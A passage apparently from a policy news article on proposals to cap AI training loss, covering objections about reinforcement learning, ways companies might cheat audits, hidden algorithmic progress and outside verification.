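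Kaplan's objection to capping only pretraining is harder to answer. The Rupture Brief reports that he expects developers would scale up reinforcement learning instead, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Ivanov concludes that if the results for open-weight models also hold for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most cut the speed of progress by about half.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model trained never to write the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet would have an infinite loss on any text that contains the letter. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, or disagree about whether a change to the training data counted as cheating.

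Under a limit, as during a pause, researchers would keep finding better algorithms that their companies could not fully use. A company could combine those algorithms with its larger machines and catch up quickly if the limit ended or if it broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit algorithmic progress too, but they support Pachocki's proposal because the extra time would be useful and developers could tighten the rules later.

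Someone would also have to check the measurements. Neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside verification, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan's post suggests evaluators who work inside the companies, and Anthropic has begun letting some in.
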